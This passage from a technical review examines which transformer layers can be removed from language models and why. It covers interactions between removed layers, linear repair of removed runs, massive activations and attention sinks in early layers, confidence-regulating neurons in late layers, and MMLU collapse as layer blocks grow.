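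The rise in loss for each pruned model was measured on 16 short passages from WikiText-2, and perplexity was reported on 16 others. With so little text, chance can decide which of two similar sets of removed layers scores better. The best set on the first 16 passages was also the best on the others in 13 of 17 settings. For the two models that were rechecked, agreement reached 100% with 64 passages. All the text was in English.

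Between 15% and 29% of the groups in each model, usually the first ones, were critical, meaning that removing any one of them more than doubled perplexity. Pairs of critical groups had large negative interactions. Removing both did much less damage than the sum of removing each alone, because the model had already failed without one of them. Every optimal removal kept all the critical groups.

Because these terms are negative, considering pairs alone can badly underestimate the damage. Suppose that each of four critical groups raises the loss by 5 nats when removed alone, and each of the six pairs has an interaction of −4. Without the higher-order terms, the predicted change in loss from removing all four is 20 − 24 = −4 nats, which would be an improvement. When Su and colleagues chose layers by such a pairwise calculation, perplexity was 189 to 226,000 times that of the true optimum.

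The remaining groups interacted in the opposite way. Removing two of them did more damage than the sum of their separate scores, and the excess was largest for neighbouring groups. It faded roughly exponentially with distance, with a decay length of 2.9 layers in Gemma and 6.4 in Llama. A decay length of three layers means that the excess shrinks by 63% for every three layers of extra distance. The excess was close to zero beyond about ten layers.

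Interactions between layer groups accounted for more of the damage as more groups were removed. In Qwen3-1.7B, the average error from adding up single-group scores was 21% of the average loss increase with two groups removed and 50% with six. In Llama, it rose from 7% to 25%. With three groups removed, interactions between pairs explained 52% to 76% of the difference between the actual loss increase and the sum. Interactions among larger sets of nearby groups became more important when more than three groups were removed.

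### Why a contiguous block is a poor choice without repair

If nearby layers have the largest positive interactions, removing a contiguous block incurs more of them than any other choice. Suppose that each of four groups costs 0.10 nats alone, and that the interaction is 0.12 between neighbours, 0.06 at two steps and 0.03 at three. Ignoring higher-order terms, a block of four costs

4 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.12 + 2 × 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.91 nats.

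Removing two pairs far apart in the stack raises the loss by 0.64 nats, and removing four widely separated groups raises it by 0.40. In real models the groups with the lowest individual scores tend to lie close together, so spreading out the removal means leaving some of them in place and removing higher-scoring groups instead. The best set to remove balances low individual scores against small interactions.

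In all four models, the best set of four or more groups to remove consisted of two or three separate runs of consecutive layers. The table gives the share of groups that were critical and how much higher perplexity was after removing the best contiguous block than after removing the best set of any shape.

| Model | Critical groups | 3 groups removed | 4 removed | 5 removed | 6 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
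| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 of 14 | 0% | 28% | 77% | 588% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5 of 17 | 64% | 252% | 512% | 447% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 of 16 | 32% | 34% | 76% | 190% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 of 20 | 0% | 18% | not tested | not tested |

When four to six groups are removed, the excess perplexity ranges from 18% to 588%, or from 0.17 to 1.93 nats of loss. Choosing the groups with the lowest individual scores also produced an almost contiguous set. Removing four groups chosen this way left perplexity 33% above the optimum in Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it in Gemma.

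Jansen, Rausch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization*, also argue against contiguous blocks, but their evidence is weaker. They multiply each layer's output by a factor set to 1 and use gradients to estimate how lowering each pair of factors would affect the loss. This gives a table H of estimated effects, and the score of a removal is the sum of the entries H_ij for all removed layers i and j. Hundreds of millions of removals can then be compared without running the pruned models. For removing half of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best-scoring set was layers 14, 16–24 and 26–31, counting from 0. This set is almost contiguous, since only layers 15 and 25 are kept between 14 and 31. Removing a more scattered set, which included layer 2, gave better results on several tests, but only after retraining, because scores on all the tests were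 close to chance before it.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, found that interactions between layers made less practical difference. They compared six elaborate searches with a simpler method, which removes the layers with the lowest individual scores. With nine layers removed from Llama-3.1-8B, the simple method gave a perplexity of 22.7 on C4 and the best search gave 21.3. In Qwen3-8B the gap was larger, 29.5 against 23.6. These results may well be compatible with those of Su and colleagues, because Kim and colleagues did not test Gemma, where the simple method did worst. They also did not know the exact optimum, so their searches could all have missed a better set of layers to remove.

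### Explanations that failed

Kim and colleagues attribute the interactions to later layers receiving unfamiliar input once an earlier layer is removed. Su and colleagues tested this by replacing each missing group's output with its average instead of zero. The interaction between neighbours was 0.55 nats with the averages and 0.38 with zeros. Because it did not shrink, they conclude that it comes from the lost computation. The test is not quite decisive, because an average corrects only the constant part of the shift, not the part that varies with the text.

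The measurements ruled out three other explanations for the interactions. Removing a neighbour might also remove its correction for the missing layer, but the share of a missing layer's contribution that later layers restored had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the interactions, against 0.72 for distance. Loss does rise faster as errors accumulate, so a second error adds more loss than the first. But this effect was still 0.24 nats for distant groups, whose total interaction is zero, so it cannot explain why interactions fade with distance. Finally, the change in logits from a joint removal differed from the sum of the separate changes by 50% to 70%, so much of the interaction arises inside the network rather than when the model converts logits into a loss.

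Evidence partly supports the idea that nearby layers compute similar things. Su and colleagues used centred kernel alignment to measure how similar the outputs of different layer groups were. Among pairs of groups the same distance apart, those with more similar outputs had larger interactions in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama, with partial correlations of 0.37 and 0.36. The relationship was weak in Qwen3-14B (0.11) and absent in Gemma (−0.06). The cause is still unknown.

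### Replacing missing layers with a linear map

In the experiments so far, nothing replaced the removed layers. A pruned model usually works better with a repair, and the repairs that take the least compute need no training. *ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) introduced one that replaces a run of layers with a single matrix. Su and colleagues used this method, including in the comparison of MMLU and perplexity at the start.

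The researchers first run the intact model on some sample text. At each token they record three vectors: m, the output of the MLP in the last layer before the run; y, the residual stream just before that output joins it; and h, the stream after the last layer of the run. In the intact model, the kept layer produces y + m, and the run then turns this into h. The repair looks for a matrix T that gets as close as possible to h in one step:

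y + mT ≈ h.

If M, Y and H hold these vectors for all the tokens, one token per row, the T with the smallest total squared error is

T = (MᵀM)⁻¹ Mᵀ(H − Y).

Suppose that each vector is a single number. At one token m is 1 and the repair needs to produce h − y = 3. At another, m is 2 and the target is 5. Skipping the run without a repair amounts to setting T to 1, which gives 1 and 2 and leaves errors of 2 and 3. The least-squares answer is

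T = (1 × 3 + 2 × 5) / (1² + 2²) = 2.6,

which gives 2.6 and 5.2 and leaves errors of only 0.4 and 0.2.

In Llama-3.1-8B, T is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, but it doesn't make the model larger. The last step of an MLP is already multiplication by a matrix W, so Su and colleagues replaced W with the product WT. (Gemma normalises the MLP's output first, so the repair needs an extra matrix there.) They fitted a separate T for each run of removed layers, using 128 passages from WikiText-2 and a small penalty on large entries. This method cannot repair a run that starts at the first layer, because there is no kept layer before it.

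A linear map cannot reproduce everything the missing layers did, because it works on one token at a time and cannot combine information across tokens as attention does. It can still have a very large effect on perplexity. Shopkhoev and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage.

| Repair | Perplexity | Average accuracy on six tests |
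|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.1 | 70% |
| No repair | 2,217 | 58% |
| Rotation or reflection only | 701 | 60% |
| Rescaling of each entry only | 89 | 62% |
| Any linear map | 21 | 62% |

Simply rescaling each entry of the MLP's output undid most of the rise in perplexity from skipping these layers. Much of that rise therefore came from giving later layers input of the wrong scale, a form of spoofing. Accuracy rose by only four points while perplexity fell a hundredfold.

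### How repair changes which layers to remove

One matrix covers a whole run, and the researchers fit it to the combined effect of all the layers in that run. Any interaction among those layers is part of what the matrix approximates, so removing neighbours no longer carries the same penalty. In Llama, with six groups missing, interactions fell from 57% of the average loss increase to 28%. In Gemma they fell only from 66% to 52%. (The starting figures are higher than those given earlier, probably because this comparison leaves out critical groups.)

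Repairs to separate runs of layers don't combine so well. Su and colleagues fitted every repair matrix to the intact model, but in the pruned model the second matrix receives input that contains the error left by the first. With two runs removed, the sum of their individual losses after repair explained 80% to 90% of the variation in total damage. With six removed, it explained at most 44%, and in one model it was worse than predicting the average every time. Refitting the later matrices on the repaired model brought little or no improvement.

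With repair, the best removal became one or two contiguous blocks. Removing the best single block was optimal in 9 of the 18 combinations of model and number of groups removed, and within 5% of optimal in 13. The table shows perplexities for the largest removals.

| Model | Layers removed | Intact | Best set without repair | Same set, repaired | Best set with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12 of 28 | 26.5 | 229.2 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
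| Gemma-3-4B | 12 of 34 | 32.0 | 93.5 | 64.1 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 13.7 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 of 40 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 19.1 |

Choosing layers first and repairing afterwards gave a worse model in every case. In Qwen3-14B, the repair even raised the perplexity of the scattered set. The reverse mistake did more damage. When Su and colleagues chose layers with a search that included the repair, then removed those layers without repairing the model, perplexity was on average four times as high.

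Shopkhoev and colleagues choose the block by cosine distance, which for a single layer is the same as Block Influence. They report that this finds the best block of eight layers, or one close to it, in Llama-3-8B. Su and colleagues found that it gave a perplexity 11% to 189% higher than the optimum with the repair in place. The results differ partly because Shopkhoev and colleagues judged blocks by accuracy rather than perplexity. When Su and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, removing the block chosen by cosine distance left the model among the most accurate, but its perplexity was 79% higher than when they removed the layers chosen with the repair in place.

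### Reading a single-layer map

Both low and high scores on a single-layer map can mislead. Layer 12 in the invented example had a low score, but removing it did a lot of damage once its neighbours were gone. A layer that mostly rescales the stream in a predictable way may have a high score because skipping it does great damage, but a matrix can replace it with little loss, so its importance depends on whether the researcher repairs the model.

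With a repair, what matters is the error that remains and how strongly the loss responds to it. Su and colleagues turned this into a score for a contiguous block:

score = sum over all tokens t of (g_t · δ_t)².

Here δ_t is the difference between the repaired stream and the original one after the block, and g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream at that point. An error in a direction that does not affect the loss adds nothing to the score. For blocks of a given length, the average rank correlation between this score and the true damage after repair ranged from 0.53 to 0.86 across models, compared with −0.21 to 0.36 for cosine distance.

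Su and colleagues tested only one linear repair, so other repairs could favour other layers. *SHIFT-LLM* (2026) describes one that approximates the missing contribution to the stream. In Qwen2.5-14B with a quarter of the layers removed, this repair raised average accuracy by 3.0 points for layers selected by Block Influence and by 5.4 points for layers selected by a reverse-order rule. The second model started from a lower score, so it had more to regain. Fine-tuning, which Gromov and colleagues use as a repair, can also narrow the differences between selection methods. In Llama-3.1-8B with eight layers removed, perplexity was 40.4 with the block chosen by cosine distance and 22.6 with the layers that Su and colleagues chose under repair. After 200 steps of further training on C4, these fell to 29.2 and 21.3.

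The exact optima all minimise perplexity, but this does not always preserve accuracy. In 10 of 14 comparisons, the set with the lowest perplexity had the highest accuracy on a group of five commonsense and science tests, or came within one standard error of the highest. In the other four, a different set scored 2 to 7 points higher. Perplexity and accuracy conflicted more on WinoGrande and, as the opening comparison showed, on MMLU.

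## Why perplexity depends on the first and last layers

If perplexity depends mainly on the first and last layers, removing layers from either end of the stack should increase loss much more than removing them from the middle, so a plot of layer importance should be U-shaped. Sreenivas and colleagues found roughly this shape when they removed contiguous blocks from Llama 3.1 8B. Single-layer plots for larger models are more lopsided.

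### Maps of three models

Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, removed each layer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in turn and measured perplexity on C4. Both models have 80 layers. Removing one of the first few raised perplexity above 10,000, a loss of more than 9.2 nats. Uniform guessing in Llama would give a loss of 11.8. Removing a later layer did far less damage, though the damage grew with depth. Chen and Wei saw the same pattern in two models they trained themselves.

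The least important layers on these maps therefore come soon after the first few, rather than in the middle. The early third of an 80-layer model runs to about layer 27, and most of those layers matter less for perplexity than the middle ones do. The claim that perplexity depends on early layers holds for a handful at the very start. Whether it holds for a larger group of early layers depends on whether the group includes that handful.

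The map of Nvidia's Nemotron-H 8B is closer to a U, with the components that matter most at the start and end. In *Minitron-SSM*, Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) removed one component at a time and measured the KL divergence from the intact model, averaged over 256 text samples. The paper counts 52 layers, but each is a single sublayer, either an MLP, attention or Mamba-2. A Mamba-2 sublayer summarises the preceding text in a fixed-size memory.

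A sublayer's importance depends on its type as well as its depth. Between the two ends, importance rises and falls from one sublayer to the next. Removing an MLP from the middle did more damage than removing the Mamba sublayers beside it, while near the ends the Mamba sublayers mattered more. Only four of the 52 sublayers are attention. The first was among the least important in the whole model, although it comes early, and the other three mattered more than their neighbours.

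Studies differ on how much deleting the last layers raises perplexity. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly. Part of the disagreement may come from the scale of the plots, because an increase of half a nat looks tiny on a plot that also shows an increase of seven. Still, the evidence that the first layers are critical is much more consistent than the evidence that deleting the last layers raises perplexity steeply.

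### From tokens to contextual features

A token's embedding contains no information about its context. The word "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, and a rare word may enter the model as several fragments that mean little on their own. Lad and colleagues propose that models process text in four stages. In the first, detokenisation, early layers combine each token with its neighbours and turn the raw embeddings into features of words and phrases. Later layers refine those features, convert them into predictions and then sharpen the predictions. The four stages are a hypothesis based on eight models, but the first one fits the maps well. Without layer 1, layer 2 has to work on raw embeddings, which it never received in training.

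The error from skipping an early layer also passes through more layers than the error from skipping a late one, and those layers can enlarge or shrink it. In an 80-layer model, an error from skipping the first layer passes through 79 others. It would grow to about ten times its original size if each layer enlarged it by 3%, and shrink to about 9% of its original size if each layer reduced it by 3%.

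This inheritance can explain only part of the damage. If it explained all of it, the damage from skipping a layer would decline steadily from the first layer to the last, because each successive layer has fewer layers after it. In Chen and Wei's maps, the damage instead rises after the first few layers. Skipping layer 10 changes the input of 70 later layers, yet it does less harm than skipping a layer near the end. So the first layers must also contribute something that the rest of the stack depends on and cannot replace.

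### Massive activations

Part of that contribution has little to do with the meaning of the text. The extremely large entries of the residual stream that Owen and colleagues studied are called massive activations, after *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

When Llama-2-7B processes a short sentence, the residual stream after a middle layer contains about 40,000 numbers, and at most four of them are massive. The largest is around 2,000, while the median size is 0.2. The massive values always occupy the same two of the 4,096 entries in a token's vector, and they occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. Owen and colleagues report that in Gemma 3 they can exceed 65,536, the upper limit of a common 16-bit number format, and cause numerical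 errors.

Sun, Chen and colleagues found that zeroing these entries in Llama-2-7B ruins the model's predictions, while fixing each at its average value does no harm. Owen and colleagues later reported the same result. The same was true of Llama-2-13B, where zeroing the entries raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729. In Llama-2-7B, zeroing them also cut average accuracy on five tests from 69.0% to 36.8%, slightly below the 40% expected from guessing. Zeroing the same number of ordinary entries had no effect.

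A single MLP can create such large values because of its design. In most current models, the MLP computes

MLP(h) = W_down [SiLU(W_gate h) × (W_up h)],

where h is the normalised input and the multiplication is entry by entry. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Both factors grow with the input, so a large input has a roughly squared effect on the output.

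Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the effect to a single entry of h. In Llama-3.2-1B, this is entry 894 of 2,048. In one example its value was 8.8 at the first token, where every other entry was below 2 in size, and between about −0.8 and 1.0 at the other tokens. They prove that if one entry has a large value x, the output is approximately

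MLP(h) ≈ x² y*,

where y* is a fixed vector that depends only on the weights. Squaring turns 8.8 into 77 and leaves 1 at 1. In this model, y* consists almost entirely of one column of W_down, and the few large entries of that column are where the massive activations appear.

To check that entry 894 causes massive activations, Mao and colleagues fed the MLP random numbers. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest number into that entry, but not when they moved it into either of two others. They found a controlling entry in an early MLP of all six models they studied: layer 2 in four models, layer 3 in Ministral-3-3B, and layer 5 of 64 in QwQ-32B. In some models, the entry has to be strongly negative instead of positive. They did not study mixture-of-experts models, which have several MLPs per layer.

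Mao and colleagues' account partly contradicts *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), which also describes the MLP as a quadratic amplifier. Sun, Canziani and colleagues assume that SiLU barely changes its input at the affected tokens. Mao and colleagues found this approximately true in only one of their six models, Llama-2-7B, which is also the model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues analysed in most detail. The two papers disagree about how the amplifier works, but both place it in the early layers.

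The first token triggers the amplifier because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map pushes its vector in the direction that the MLP amplifies. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every token in the vocabulary at the first position in seven models, and at least 98% of the tokens produced massive activations. *House of Cards* (2024) reports an exception in Mistral-7B, where the first full stop may produce them instead of an ordinary first token. Adding the special token that marks the beginning of a text moves the massive activations back to the first position.

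Other layers near the end of the stack cancel the massive activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. The table converts the sublayer numbers reported by Sun, Canziani and colleagues into layer numbers.

| Model | Layers | Created in layer | Cancelled in layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 4 | 39 and 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
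| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

The removal of the constants probably explains little of why perplexity depends on the last layers. Late layers remove the constants that early layers create, but failing to remove them directly affects the predictions at only a few positions. If a passage of 2,000 tokens has two such positions and the loss at each rises by 9 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.009 nats. Failing to create the constants is much more serious, because every later token uses them through attention.

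### Attention sinks

For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. These weights must add up to 1, even when nothing in the earlier text is relevant to the head. Many heads put most of the weight on the first token or a punctuation mark, whatever the text is about. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

Massive activations help create sinks because the model normalises each token's vector before each attention sublayer. Suppose that the first token's vector has 4,096 entries, of which two are 2,500 and −1,500 and the rest have magnitude 0.2. Normalisation rescales the vector from a length of about 2,915 to 64, the square root of 4,096, so the two large entries become 55 and −33 and the others shrink to 0.004. If an ordinary token's entries all had magnitude 0.2, the same step would increase them to 1. Normalisation therefore removes nearly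 everything specific to the first token, and attention receives almost the same vector in every text. Heads can learn to use this vector as a fixed place to put unneeded weight. In Llama-2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues saw attention concentrate on these tokens from layer 3 onwards, immediately after the massive activations appear.

Mao and colleagues tested the connection between massive activations and attention to the first token in Llama-3.2-1B by changing only the controlling entry at that token. Normally, the first token received 89% of the attention in the next layer, averaged over heads and positions. When they made the entry strongly negative, the massive activations vanished and the share fell to about 46%. Some of the remaining share would occur even if the model didn't favor the first token, because the first token can attend only to itself and the second only to itself and the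 first. In a ten-token sentence, even attention would give the first token 29% on average.

If removing an early layer eliminates the sink, heads throughout the rest of the stack may spread this weight over tokens they would normally ignore. This would explain why some early layers are critical. Zhang and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B fit this explanation, since the only cornerstone sublayers they found were the two in layer 1 and the MLP of layer 2. Mao and colleagues also located the source of massive activations there, in a DeepSeek model built on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. However, the explanation does not cover layer 1 itself, because removing it also deprives the model of contextual features.

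Models do not need massive activations to predict text well. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each and changed how the layers normalise their vectors.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each sublayer (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each sublayer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
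| After each sublayer, and on part of attention's input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function of each entry instead | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are. All three alternatives kept the sinks but had much smaller activations, and perplexity was no worse. In another experiment, a gate on each head's output removed both the sinks and the massive activations with little effect on perplexity. The layer that creates the massive activations is therefore important because of how standard models happen to develop. If the explanation for critical layers is right, removing that early layer from one of the retrained models should do much less damage than removing it from a standard model.

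### Watching a prediction form

Late layers have a different role, because their output soon has to become a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One way to watch this happen is the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and final matrix to the residual stream after an earlier layer:

logits after layer l = W_U Norm(h_l).

Here W_U is the final matrix. The lens shows which token the model would predict if the stack ended at layer l. It can underestimate what earlier layers have computed, because they may represent the results in directions that W_U does not decode.

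The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, corrects for this. It first applies a linear map and a constant shift, fitted separately for each layer so that the result comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction:

logits after layer l = W_U Norm(A_l h_l + b_l).

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied both lenses to GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. The table gives the share of tokens for which the top prediction was correct.

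| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 8 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 12 (output) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

With the logit lens, the last four layers appear to account for 22 of the 39 points. The tuned lens reduces their share to 14, so these layers partly translate existing information into directions that the final matrix can use. The remaining 14 points reflect a real improvement in the predictions, or at least one that a linear map could not provide.

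Under the tuned lens, the top prediction is correct after at least one layer for 47% of tokens, but after the final layer for only 39%. Later layers therefore replace a correct top prediction with a wrong one for about 8% of tokens.

Skipping the last layer sends the previous layer's output straight to the final normalisation and matrix, which is the same calculation that the logit lens makes. The table therefore also shows the effect of removing the last layers. Removing layer 12 of GPT-2 Small lowers next-token accuracy from 39.0% to 34.4%, removing the last two layers lowers it to 29.5%, and removing the last four lowers it to 17.0%. The tuned lens results show the accuracy when a linear map compensates for the removed layers.

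### How loss can rise without a fall in accuracy

Accuracy depends only on which option is most probable, while loss depends on how probable the correct option is. Suppose a model gives four options the following probabilities before and after an ablation.

| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.22 |

Option A still has the highest probability, so the answer still counts as correct. But the loss on that token rises from −log 0.60 = 0.51 to −log 0.30 = 1.20, an increase of 0.69 nats. If the probability of every correct token in a text halved, perplexity would double, even if accuracy stayed the same.

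An answer can also change when the loss barely does. If the probability of the correct option falls from 0.30 to 0.29 while that of a wrong one rises from 0.29 to 0.30, the answer becomes wrong, but the loss rises by only 0.03 nats. A layer that mainly adjusts confidence could therefore have a large effect on perplexity and almost none on exam scores, while a layer that changes the ranking of two close options could affect exam scores with little effect on perplexity.

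### Neurons that regulate confidence

Researchers have found parts of the last layer that adjust confidence. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied individual neurons in the last MLP, meaning single entries of its wide intermediate vector. They focused on "entropy neurons", which have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. (Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens.)

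In GPT-2 Small, the final matrix converts 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the residual stream barely affect any logit. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those directions. Their output makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final normalisation divides it by a larger number and all the logits shrink.

For example, suppose three possible tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If an entropy neuron doubles the length of the vector, the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The order is the same, but the model is less confident. This raises the loss by 0.29 nats if the first token is correct, but lowers it by 1.21 nats if the model was confidently wrong and the third token is correct.

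To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's value with its average, first normally and then with the scale of the final normalisation held fixed. For 100 random neurons, the effect on the loss was about the same in both cases. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with the scale fixed, so these neurons act largely through the normalisation. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2-7B.

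In one web text, GPT-2 Small confidently but wrongly predicted that "Mes" would continue as "otherapy", and an entropy neuron reduced the loss there. The same neuron responds to repetition. When a sequence of 100 tokens appears twice in a row, the model becomes very confident the second time. Preventing the neuron from rising above its average activation during the repeat lowered the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron normally reduces that confidence.

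Another group, "token frequency neurons", changes confidence by moving predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency. When a model is uncertain, falling back on these frequencies helps because common tokens are the safest guess. In Pythia-410M, one of these neurons unexpectedly suppressed common tokens. This brought predictions closer to the true frequencies, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often. Stolfo and colleagues caution that they studied only two kinds of neuron and that the effects vary between models.

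### The last MLP of GPT-2 Small

Balogh examined all 3,072 neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, using 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. He sorted them by when they are active and what they add to the output. Neuron 2123 is strongly active on 11.3% of tokens, mostly where the next token is hard to predict. He identified 20 "exception" neurons, including 2123, that tend to be active on such tokens, and seven "consensus" neurons that are active on most ordinary text. He could not individually interpret the other neurons, which number about 3,040.

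He then set groups of exception neurons to zero and measured perplexity:

| Neurons removed | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.79 | |
| 5 "core" neurons | 31.86 | +0.2% |
| 10 "differentiators" | 32.20 | +1.3% |
| 5 "specialists" | 31.69 | −0.3% |
| All 20 | 32.44 | +2.1% |

The five core neurons produce 54% of the MLP's output by size on the difficult tokens, yet removing them barely changes perplexity. Balogh thinks they reset the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "in", and that other neurons then adjust it. Stolfo and colleagues' results suggest another interpretation, because four of their six entropy neurons are among Balogh's 20, and two of those four are core neurons. Entropy neurons are defined as having a large output but little direct effect on the logits. Balogh describes the neurons by the words their output favours, but Stolfo and colleagues warn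 that this method can miss effects that pass through the normalisation.

The MLP's effect also depends on how predictable the text is. The MLP raised the probability of the correct token by an average of 0.187 when none of the seven consensus neurons was active, but lowered it by 0.020 when all seven were. Because predictable tokens are far more common, these figures imply an average reduction of about 0.01 over all tokens.

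The MLP can lower the average probability of the correct token and still reduce the loss. Suppose two correct tokens have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01, and the MLP changes them to 0.80 and 0.05. Their average probability falls from 0.455 to 0.425, but their average loss also falls, from 2.36 to 1.61 nats, because the loss penalises very low probabilities heavily. An MLP that spreads probability over more tokens would produce this pattern.

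Balogh also tested whether the MLP supplies facts, using 160 prompts such as one about the capital of France. The MLP's output alone put the right answer among the ten most probable tokens for only 18 prompts, mostly heavily constrained phrases such as "300,000 km per second". So in this model, the last MLP affects perplexity but stores little factual knowledge that it can supply alone. The study covers one small model from 2019 and one kind of text. Balogh found no similar grouping of neurons in the other 11 layers and predicts that larger models have it in their last layer, but has not tested this. The grouping is also descriptive, since removing neuron 2123, the best indicator of difficult tokens, changes perplexity by less than 0.1%.

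### How much calibration can explain

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that tokens with a probability of 80% come next 80% of the time. If removing late layers mostly spoiled calibration, perplexity would rise while the order of the options stayed the same. The damage would also be easy to undo. Temperature scaling, which *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a standard correction, divides every logit by one number T:

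p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(z_j / T).

Raising T above 1 lowers confidence and reducing it below 1 raises confidence, but neither changes the ranking. The four-option example above shows pure miscalibration, because dividing the original logits by 6.25 produces the second set of probabilities. Multiplying the new logits by 6.25 would restore the original logits and remove the entire increase in loss.

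The lens results show that calibration cannot be the whole explanation. Without its last layer, GPT-2 Small predicts the right token 34.4% of the time instead of 39.0%, and changing the temperature cannot recover those 4.6 points. The tuned lens, a linear repair, recovers 2.9 of them. Without the last four layers, accuracy falls by 22 points, and the tuned lens recovers only 7.6. As more late layers are removed, a larger share of the damage is in the predictions themselves.

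The known confidence neurons also look too weak to account for the effect. Removing all 20 of Balogh's exception neurons, which include four entropy neurons, raised the loss by 0.02 nats, while skipping the whole last layer of Llama-2-7B raised it by 0.56 nats in Men and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the remaining neurons may also affect confidence. For example, they may help remove features that are no longer useful, which is how the last layer sharpens predictions in Lad and colleagues' final stage.

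These results limit how much of the added loss calibration can explain, but they don't measure its share. A simple test would be to remove the late layers, fit the temperature T on one set of passages, and measure how much of the added loss disappears on another. If most of it disappeared, late layers would matter for perplexity mainly because they set the right level of confidence.

Exam scores cannot replace this test. In the comparison at the start, removing deep layers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repairing the gap raised the loss by 1.06 nats but lowered the MMLU score by only 1.3 points. MMLU compares only the probabilities of four answer letters, so either lower confidence or worse predictions of ordinary text could produce that result.

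Both 80-layer models on Chen and Wei's maps were further trained as assistants, so even the intact versions may be miscalibrated on web text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, because its objective penalises miscalibration, but that later reinforcement learning can undo this. The further training probably does not explain the rise with depth, because Chen and Wei found the same rise in the models they had only pretrained.

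## Which layers knowledge tests depend on

The claim about knowledge tasks compares middle layers with late ones. It excludes early layers because removing them severely damages performance in general. Much of the early evidence that models don't need their late layers for knowledge tests comes from Gromov and colleagues, who removed longer and longer blocks of layers from seven open models and tested the shortened models on MMLU.

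### A flat line, then a collapse

For each block length, Gromov and colleagues removed the block with the smallest angular distance between its input and output, which was usually a deep one. They tested each pruned model before and after repairing it by fine-tuning on 164 or 328 million tokens of C4.

MMLU scores barely changed as the block grew, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. Fine-tuning delayed the drop only slightly. The table shows the block length at which the drop happened. The fourth column gives the layer where a block of that length would start if it ended just before the model's last layer.

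| Model | Layers | Share removed at collapse | Such a block starts at layer | Middle third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 45–55% | 14–18 | 12–21 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 45–55% | 18–22 | 14–27 |
| Llama-2-70B | 80 | 45–55% | 36–44 | 28–53 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 35% | 21 | 12–21 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 25% | 24 | 12–21 |
| Qwen-7B | 32 | 20% | 26 | 12–21 |
| Qwen-14B | 40 | 20% | 32 | 14–27 |

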